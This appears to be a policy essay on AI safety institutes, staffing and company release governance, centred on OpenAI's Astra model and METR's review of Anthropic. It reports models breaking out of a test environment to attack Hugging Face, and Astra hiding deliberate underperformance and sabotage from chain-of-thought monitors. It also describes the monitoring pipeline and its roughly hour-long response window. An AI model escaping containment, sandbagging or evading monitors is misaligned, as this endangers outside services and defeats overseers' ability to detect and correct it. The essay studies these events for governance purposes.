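| CAISSI | Voluntary agreements | None of its own | Has stopped publishing its evaluations |
| UK AISI | Voluntary, often before release | None; it does research | Evaluations, research and free testing software |
| EU AI Office | Can require it under the AI Act | Enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models | Guidance on the Act |
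| German institute | Not yet settled | None expected | Proposals favour regular assessments for the federal government |

By June 2026, the Trump administration had reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, members of Congress began asking why. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker, but the centre had previously published overall results. ABC News contrasts its silence with American car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars and share the data with the public. Without published results, other laboratories cannot find errors in the centre's work, and buyers cannot use it to choose between models.

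The EU AI Office has the legal powers that the American and British institutes lack. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to provide information and access to a model, and it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. But the office can make little use of these powers unless its staff know which version of a model to request and how to test it. The office also has a narrower purpose than a national security institute because, as LawAI points out, its remit covers the EU market as a whole, while member states remain responsible for national security.

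Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set up its own institute. It began as a small group within two agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. A government spokesperson said in early August that the group was already at work. LawAI reports that proposals for the annual budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million, roughly the British level. The government has not settled the institute's legal form, location or exact remit. Until Germany has its own testers, it depends on what institutes abroad choose to share.

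The German arrangement could discourage developers from voluntarily showing unreleased models to the new institute, because doing so might give evidence to their regulator. The Federal Network Agency helps enforce the AI Act in Germany and could ask the Commission to act against a developer. LawAI suggests that the institute give the two agencies only general findings about AI risks and keep information about individual developers to itself. This would probably make developers more willing to cooperate, but staff who found a serious fault in a particular model could not tell the officials with the power to act on it. An exception for severe and immediate dangers seems sensible, though each exception would give developers another reason to share less.

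### Two governments test the same model

In April 2026, the US centre, then called CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It combined the model's scores on benchmarks in several subjects into one measure of capability, then compared the result with scores for the best publicly released American models over time. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier. But it was the most capable Chinese model the centre had tested, and did best in mathematics, software engineering and natural science, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026).

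The AI Security Institute tested the same model and another open model, GLM-5.2, only on hacking. It found that both performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Both results can be right, because a model may be closer to the frontier in hacking than in other subjects. But they would lead to different decisions. Suppose a company restricts a new model's hacking abilities to trusted defenders. The lag of open models gives a rough estimate of how long the defenders have before attackers can download something similar. The American figure is eight months and the British figure is four to seven, so patching that takes six months would finish in time by the first estimate but might finish too late by the second. The gap is also shrinking, so withholding a model gains less time than it did in 2025.

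Both evaluations covered models that people could already download. This made the tests easy to arrange, because no developer had to grant permission, but it also meant that the tests could not have prevented the models' release. An earlier American evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, likewise examined DeepSeek's models and found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. It warned that their security flaws could put application developers and consumers at risk. Such findings can help a company decide which model to build on, but they come too late to change how the developer trains or releases that model.

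Testing a model before release offers a better chance to change its safeguards, but the public evidence that this happens is weaker. UK AISI's cyber team tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release. The advert for a new director says the institute has "driven concrete safety improvements" at leading developers, but gives no example. The claim comes from an employer trying to attract candidates, so it is not independent evidence, although developers do have a reason to fix faults that government testers find. To show that testing led to improvements, the institute or the developer would have to publish what the testers found, what the developer changed and how the model performed afterwards.

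### Why the posts are hard to fill

AI companies compete with governments for technical staff and can pay them more. LawAI cites an industry survey that found pay for AI safety and alignment specialists had risen by 45% since 2023. UK AISI advertises salaries between £65,000 and £145,000, outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff, by adding a "technical allowance" to a civil service salary. At the top level, the base salary is £76,475 and the allowance is £68,525, nearly half of the total. The employer's pension contribution of about 29% applies only to the base salary.

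German law makes such an arrangement harder because bodies that receive federal funding generally may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. LawAI therefore proposes setting up the new institute as a state-owned company, modelled on SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself when it has compelling reasons to pay more. The law also lets SPRIND carry some money over from one financial year to the next, which would help an institute whose research priorities may change within weeks. Setting up the institute as a company would not be enough without a similar law.

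Hiring is often too slow as well, and a candidate with several offers is unlikely to wait months. Candidates in this field normally expect to start work within a week of applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, took about 103 days on average to fill critical posts in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the trade publication Government Executive.

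British civil service jobs normally require a fair and open competition. In 2024, UK AISI asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, for a faster route. The Commission developed "Class Approvals", which let the institute fill certain kinds of post, under set conditions, without asking permission for each person. Candidates still have to pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute has to report regularly on how it uses the approvals. The Commission gradually allowed more of these appointments and has since extended the approach to other organisations. Hiring probably still takes longer than a week, since technical applicants face one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews.

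The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 exceptions for senior appointments at the institute between April and October 2025, each to a temporary post of 24 months. The posts include the head of testing, the head of alignment and the chief information security officer. Unless the institute extends these posts or makes them permanent, it will have to replace much of its senior technical staff during 2027. New staff can learn the current models quickly, but they will need longer to learn which of a developer's assurances have proved reliable.

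Security clearance is another difficulty. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, but according to its *Careers* page, the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires at least ten. A researcher who has just moved to the UK may therefore be able to test a model but not attend a classified meeting about who might misuse it. Wallich names this as a real obstacle, along with rigid promotion structures. He also warns that standardised interview panels and name-blind recruitment, which hides candidates' identities to reduce bias, can make it harder to recognise unusual technical talent.

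Even a successful institute loses senior staff. Jade Leung, who helped build UK AISI and was its chief technology officer, stepped back from full-time work at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remains vice-chair. The institute now lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist. CAISI has had departures too, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House.

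The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the systems that AI-assisted hackers might attack, shows how quickly a government can lose expertise. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agency has lost nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of its workforce, since Trump took office. Its acting director planned to hire 300. *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that lawmakers have asked Congress's watchdog to find out which capabilities the agency lost. New employees may lack the knowledge of particular networks and attackers that their predecessors had.

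Even with enough money and staff, government institutes depend on developers for access to their models. UK AISI needs companies' cooperation to test models before release, and a company that disliked the results could give the institute less time with its next model or a less useful version of it. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million in public money and, as help in kind, up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits may let the lab use these models more than it could otherwise afford. But if the lab builds its work around them, a dispute with either company would disrupt that work.

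### Borrowing the expertise

A government can also borrow experts through secondment, in which an outside employer lends a member of staff for a fixed period. Britain's competition regulator brought in 12 lawyers this way in 2025, for between five and eight months. Secondment works well when the visitor has a standard skill and someone inside government can supervise the work. For testing AI models, the obvious lenders are the companies whose models are being tested. Their engineers would know how to run the models, but would have to judge their current employer or one of its rivals. Staff from universities and non-profit laboratories have less of a conflict of interest, but fewer of them have worked on the largest models.

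Governments may also need extra experts at short notice. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) considers how the US could bring technical experts into government during an AI crisis, whether it involves defence, hacking or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. It recommends flexible arrangements over plans for a fixed list of scenarios, and classifies the kinds of expertise the government might need. This seems useful for a crisis that lasts weeks, but a release decision may take only days, and experts who arrive without clearance, secure equipment or access to the model could spend those days waiting. Permanent staff would still have to keep a list of experts up to date and know which of them to call.

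Independent evaluators such as METR already have the necessary skills and can compare models from several companies. But they depend on each company for access, and the company may limit what they can publish, as Anthropic did with METR. Evaluators may also rely on developers for income.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which work for the US government under long-term agreements. The proposal responds to an executive order of June 2026, under which the director of the National Security Agency both sets a classified standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. Developers are then expected to offer those models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The Federation objects that nobody outside the process has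 the expertise and position to catch a mistake.

Under the Federation's proposal, the Department of Defense would appoint qualified centres to assess the evaluation standards, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this with the federal programme for approving cloud computing services. The candidate centres include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They have secure buildings, existing government contracts and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the staff and facilities.

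This is a good answer to the problems of clearance and developer funding, but it is less convincing on independence from the government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so the department would be choosing who checks its own agency's work. Publishing the reasons for each appointment and letting the centres report disagreements to Congress would help. The centres would still need the developers' models, and someone in the deciding agency would have to understand their reports. If two centres disagreed about whether a model had crossed the threshold, an official without technical knowledge would have little basis for choosing between them.

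These substitutes can provide specialist skills and a second opinion, but they work best alongside a permanent team that can commission the right test, notice when the results don't answer the question, and remember what happened last time. Basic knowledge elsewhere in government also helps. Wallich and a colleague developed training on advanced AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants. The training doesn't qualify them to do the testing, but it may help them ask the testers better questions.

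### Testers from the companies they test

Industry capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. UK AISI has recruited leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and many of its senior staff have temporary posts. Someone who expects to need a job at an AI company in two years has a reason not to antagonise one now. Former colleagues may also share assumptions without noticing, for instance that progress normally involves accepting some risk.

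One argument for hiring from industry is that only people who have built AI systems can test them, and there is a lot of truth in this. Someone who has trained large models is more likely to recognise that a poor score came from a badly configured tool, or that different prompting would bring out an ability the test missed. A novice might report the same score as evidence of safety. Excluding everyone with industry experience could therefore make an institute independent but easy to fool.

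Only some of this work requires experience of building AI models. A biologist may be better placed to judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen, and a security specialist to judge whether a simulated network resembles a real one. Statisticians can interpret repeated trials without having trained a model. UK AISI draws on universities and the intelligence services as well as companies. Experience of building models also doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept.

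Testers without an industry background can also be captured. A career civil servant who needs a company's permission to see its next model faces much the same pressure as a former employee, as does a laboratory that relies on the company's credits. Rules that stop staff from evaluating a recent employer, or from joining a company soon after testing its models, would reduce personal conflicts of interest. But they would also make recruitment harder, and testers would still depend on companies for access. A legal right to test, such as the one in the EU, addresses that dependence more directly.

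In the United States, critics told ABC News they feared that closer White House control could lead officials to alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the technology industry. They did not point to any finding that had been changed. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more support. A developer may want a competent government tester because customers would trust the results, or because it expects to influence the tester, and the request alone does not show which.

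Publication would make these suspicions easier to check. Britain publishes the names and job titles of most of the senior people UK AISI hires by exception, so outsiders can look up where they worked before and where they go next. When an institute also publishes its test results, other researchers can repeat the tests and check any reassuring conclusion. If CAISSI softened a finding today, outside researchers would have no report to compare with their own results.

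## How AI companies decide whether to proceed

Government testers can advise on a model, but the developer's own executives usually decide whether to train or release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, which describes how the company tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. At all three, technical staff report the evidence to senior leaders, whose company also needs to sell the model.

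### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI has described its procedure in the most detail. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold would make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI may not release it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

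OpenAI staff start with automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that indicates a model may have reached a capability threshold. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, and they treat the result as a lower bound because users may later find better ways to draw the ability out. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower work, such as expert attacks on the model or a laboratory study. A separate Safeguards Report describes how the harm could happen, what protects against each route and how much risk remains. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or changing the conditions of release.

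The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who settles disagreements among members. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

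OpenAI's directors have tried to overrule management once, in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, though not over a particular release. Most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days, a precedent that any director thinking of reversing a launch will remember.

Anthropic's central document is the Risk Report, which must give the company's reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying its models (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). This is closer to cost-benefit analysis than OpenAI's question of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, though the policy does not require anyone to quantify the benefits. Under the version in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on a model's abilities and safeguards. In its log of changes to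 the policy, Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, but this does not oblige its executives to do so.

Anthropic also has an unusual oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its board. On 29 April 2026, Anthropic authorised the Trust to request external reviews of Risk Reports, gave it the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. The approval power matters because the company could otherwise choose a lenient reviewer. The trustees cannot use any of these powers to stop a release. They would have to act through the directors they appoint, which would probably take longer than most release decisions. Because the briefings come from the company, an outside review may be the trustees' best chance of learning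 something the executives would not have told them.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets an alert level below each dangerous level of ability, so that staff have time to prepare a response before a model reaches the dangerous level. A model that reaches the dangerous level can go on general release only after a governance body has accepted the safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The framework names three councils that may review the response plan but does not specify which of them must. In 2025, the co-founder Shane Legg led one, and the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, co-chaired another. A council makes it harder for one person to approve a model alone, but the members of these councils work for Google, and Google's executives have authority over them.

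### Astra, from test to release

OpenAI first applied its procedure to a Critical model, Astra, in the summer of 2026, soon after a serious accident. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that in July, OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and four other services that OpenAI has not named. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was testing it at about the same time and could not show that its hacking abilities fell short of Critical.

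| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision or announcement |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical; slows its development and requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools |
| 18 August | Discloses a two-week pause in some training; keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the largest run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | Confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
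| 3 September | Releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI had already stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each workload before letting it resume. Smaller training runs and work on products continued. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused development for safety reasons. OpenAI wrote of "great cost" without giving a figure. Outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million, excluding the cost of the delay.

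OpenAI's written rule was stricter than its practice. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still planning the update, and some Astra training was continuing in environments that met the new security requirements. OpenAI could defend this by arguing that Astra was then only possibly Critical. By the time it confirmed the rating, it also considered the safeguards good enough, so it never publicly described Astra as a Critical model with inadequate safeguards.

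OpenAI controlled the timing of both findings. It may have acted honestly, since testing the model and strengthening its protections both took several weeks. Even so, a rule that halts development when a company confirms a danger gives the company a reason to confirm it late. OpenAI did act before confirmation, and its framework calls for extra safeguards once the company forecasts that a model will reach Critical. Halting development at that forecast would remove the incentive to delay confirmation.

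The accident and executives' judgement seem to have prompted the pause more than any written trigger did. OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, in its account of Astra's path to release, OpenAI wrote that the pause came after the attack and was meant to harden the training infrastructure.

The rating also took judgement. A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In expert-led tests, Astra broke through a hardened browser's defences and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. During a separate benchmark, it found and exploited two unknown flaws that the testers had not planted. A browser and an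 operating system are not "many" systems, so OpenAI must have inferred that the ability would carry over to others. That inference was sensible and cautious, but a company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have argued that Astra had not been shown to breach "many" systems.

OpenAI was less exact about how much protection would be enough, and did not say what test score would have been too low. In a test of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 83%. The overall risk is lower because real attempts are not independent and other safeguards may stop requests that Astra doesn't refuse, but nobody outside the company can work out how much lower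 from the published results.

OpenAI gave the public access to fewer of the model's capabilities than it had tested. A small group of testers received the advanced hacking functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) described this as a change in the company's launch strategy. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI was also to limit the full biological capabilities to trusted companies.

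Use of the model widened again within weeks. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works all day without supervision has more opportunities to act without authorisation than a chatbot that waits for questions, so a company's decisions about releasing a model continue after launch.

### The risk OpenAI accepted

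OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the monitoring works by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra has more control over this text and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could hide that it was deliberately underperforming on tests, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected.

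OpenAI countered that Astra also misbehaves less. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, Sol. This comparison is weaker if Astra is better at avoiding flags. If monitors caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags while misbehaving just as often. That explanation is less likely because OpenAI saw evasion mainly when it instructed the model to evade, and because Astra had a clean record in the test that tempted models to attack nearby security systems. Still, OpenAI relied partly on monitoring results when it released Astra, even though Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.

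The new procedures take one decision away from executives by letting the staff on duty stop a run without first proving danger or consulting the chief executive. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By these targets, a real breach could last about an hour after detection, which is a long time for a model that can break into systems unaided.

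### Who is left to write the reports

Meanwhile, OpenAI was reorganising the staff who supply its evidence. On 11 July, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also described his replacement as one executive in charge of both.

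By 18 August, others had left OpenAI too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist. Achiam had previously run a team of seven whose job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. OpenAI created the team in 2024 and later disbanded it, moving its staff to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

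The sharpest dispute was over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had done so at the end of July. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* connects the timing to the Hugging Face attack, the executive departures and preparations for a stock market listing that could value the company at $1 trillion. OpenAI denied the report, and a spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

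Both accounts say that senior staff in separate teams are responsible for separate dangers, and they disagree mostly over whether that still amounts to a Preparedness team. Constantin worries that no single team now considers all the dangers together. OpenAI implied in its reply that Jain does. One executive can read three reports, but she has less time than a dedicated team to look for dangers that involve more than one team's area. OpenAI's framework gives the example of a model good enough at hacking to get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

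Merging safety with research makes it easier for safety staff to change how a model is trained. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in its training data and in how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. Safety staff outside the research organisation would have had to ask for those changes. The slowdown also came after the merger, so the new structure did not stop OpenAI from acting. But the slowdown followed a public and embarrassing attack, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond, under the same structure, to a worrying test result that nobody outside the company had heard about.

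The departures may also have put pressure on the executives. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Researchers with other job offers can therefore influence a decision in which they have no formal role, but those who leave are no longer there to write the next report.

### An outside check on Anthropic

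Anthropic reached a different conclusion from OpenAI in the same week of August. It said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios saw this as a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had long been more publicly cautious than OpenAI. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's models were safer or its executives were more confident.

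In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about one of the hardest dangers to assess, that AI was speeding up the company's own research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect AI progress at double its earlier rate, or two years' progress in one, if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. If a normal year brought three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a combined ninefold gain, then a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain ($9 \times 9$). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the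 progress.

METR's second review was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had evaluators working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

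METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. On METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

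A threshold of exactly 2 falls inside all of these ranges, so the data could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR could still judge whether the company had described its own uncertainty fairly. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report, which METR had read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

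The description "less than two" was accurate for Anthropic's best estimate and put the company on the convenient side of its own threshold, but only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed how close the estimate was to that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

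METR published both documents on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence, though Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion without it. Under its policy, the company can continue after meeting the threshold, but it commits to ambitious security projects, comprehensive monitoring of its internal AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour and externally reviewed Risk Reports.

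The evaluators' account was incomplete because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check whether another evaluator would have interpreted the same evidence differently.

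Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers, which is a good reason. If a company has found a way to make AI research go twice as fast, publishing the method would increase the danger. Unfortunately, the evidence on how the acceleration works is also the evidence on whether it will continue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists as one of METR's central conclusions that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and he complains about a redaction at that point. A second evaluator with the same access could test the conclusion without making the evidence public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could request this, since it can ask for external reviews of Risk Reports.

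### One executive, two decisions

At OpenAI, the person who accepts a model's remaining risk also answers to investors for its revenue. There is a practical case for this. Slowing Astra meant stopping training runs, moving engineers to security work and spending a large share of some computing budgets on monitoring. Ordering all of that requires authority over research, computing and launches, and a safety officer without it could only have made recommendations.

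The first objection is that members of the Safety Advisory Group depend on leadership for reappointment, so members who expect an objection to be unwelcome may object only in the clearest cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that one release in ten is unsafe. An independent group objects to 90% of the unsafe releases and, by mistake, to 10% of the safe ones. If it approves a release, the chance that the release is unsafe is 1.2%. A more timid group objects to only 50% of the unsafe releases and 5% of the safe ones. If this group approves a release, the chance that it is unsafe is 5.5%, more than four times as high.

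An outsider would struggle to tell the two groups apart, because the independent group approves 82% of releases and the timid one about 90%, a difference of about one objection in ten launches. The chief executive might not be able to tell either, and could rely in good faith on advice that his power to appoint the group had weakened.

Astra is evidence that AI companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. OpenAI delayed a model it badly wanted to sell, before anyone outside could have shown that the model was Critical. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after Altman's return in 2023, called the pause a positive sign. She thinks a good pause has no fixed length but gives laboratories "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety. But the release came 27 days after the first announcement, and the Hugging Face attack meant that carrying on as usual would also have hurt OpenAI.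 Executives who accept a month's delay in those conditions might not accept six months with a rival about to launch. Freedman expects the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment inside the company.

If commercial interest had any effect at Anthropic, it was on how the company worded its results. Nobody there appears to have overruled a clear warning. The company had an estimate that could have fallen on either side of a threshold, and it gave the public the more reassuring part. This kind of selective wording is probably a more common danger than overruling a clear warning, because test results are so often unclear. An executive who would never ignore a report that a model is dangerous may still be quick to accept one that leaves room for doubt, and the staff who draft the report will know this.

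Anyone who checks the executives' decisions therefore needs to see the original evidence, not only a summary. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but unless it seeks out the underlying tests, it learns about the model from the people whose decision it is reviewing. OpenAI already commits to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Yet it did not mention the group in its announcements of 18 August, 1 September or 3 September, so the public does not know what the group recommended on Astra or whether leadership followed the recommendation. Publishing the recommendation with the decision, with sensitive details removed, would take little work and would show over time how often the chief executive overrules his advisers. If the board, rather than the chief executive, appointed the group's members, they would also have less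 reason to keep their objections to themselves.

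## Company safety commitments under competition

OpenAI's executives held Astra back for less than a month and could have changed their minds at any point. A company takes a bigger commercial risk if it promises in advance to hold back any model with inadequate safeguards until they are fixed, however long that takes. During the delay, a rival that made no such promise can take its customers.

### What a promise costs

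Suppose two companies have similar models and neither has finished its safeguards. Each can wait or release now. In this invented example, the market is worth $10 billion. The companies split it equally if both wait or both release, but a company that releases alone takes $9 billion of it. Each early release also costs both companies an expected $2 billion, because an accident would damage trust in AI and bring harsher rules for the whole industry. The table gives each company's profit in billions of dollars.

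| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: 5, B: 5 | A: −1, B: 7 |
| A releases | A: 7, B: −1 | A: 1, B: 1 |

Company A earns $2 billion more by releasing than by waiting, whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and earn $1 billion each, though they would have earned $5 billion each if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If A promises to wait regardless of what B does, B still earns more by releasing, and A loses $1 billion.

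A can do better by promising to wait only as long as B does, provided it can check on B. Let $d$ be the chance that A discovers B's plans in time and releases as well. In billions, B can then expect to earn

$$7(1-d) + 1 \times d = 7 - 6d$$

from breaking the deal and 5 from keeping it, so B should keep it if $d$ is above one-third. A's threat is believable because A does better by releasing once B has done so. If A has no way to check, its conditional promise gives B no reason to wait.

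If a rule is enforced, the companies do not need to trust each other. A fine of more than $2 billion for releasing without adequate safeguards makes waiting the better choice for each company, whatever its rival does. If the regulator catches only half the violations, the fine has to exceed $4 billion.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes to achieve something similar with rewards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company attracts staff and customers and its rivals copy it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and writes that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. In the example, extra staff and customers worth more than $2 billion to a company that waits would have the same effect as the fine. Amodei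 gives no figures, so it is hard to know whether the real reward is close to large enough.

All of this assumes that B would rather both companies waited than both released. A rival that ignored the accident costs would expect $5 billion whether both waited or both released, and $9 billion from releasing alone. Even with perfect monitoring, it would wait only if the fine for releasing were more than $4 billion.

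### From the 2023 promise to version 3.0

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first safety framework of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of ability, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), or pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. In version 2.2, of May 2025, Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

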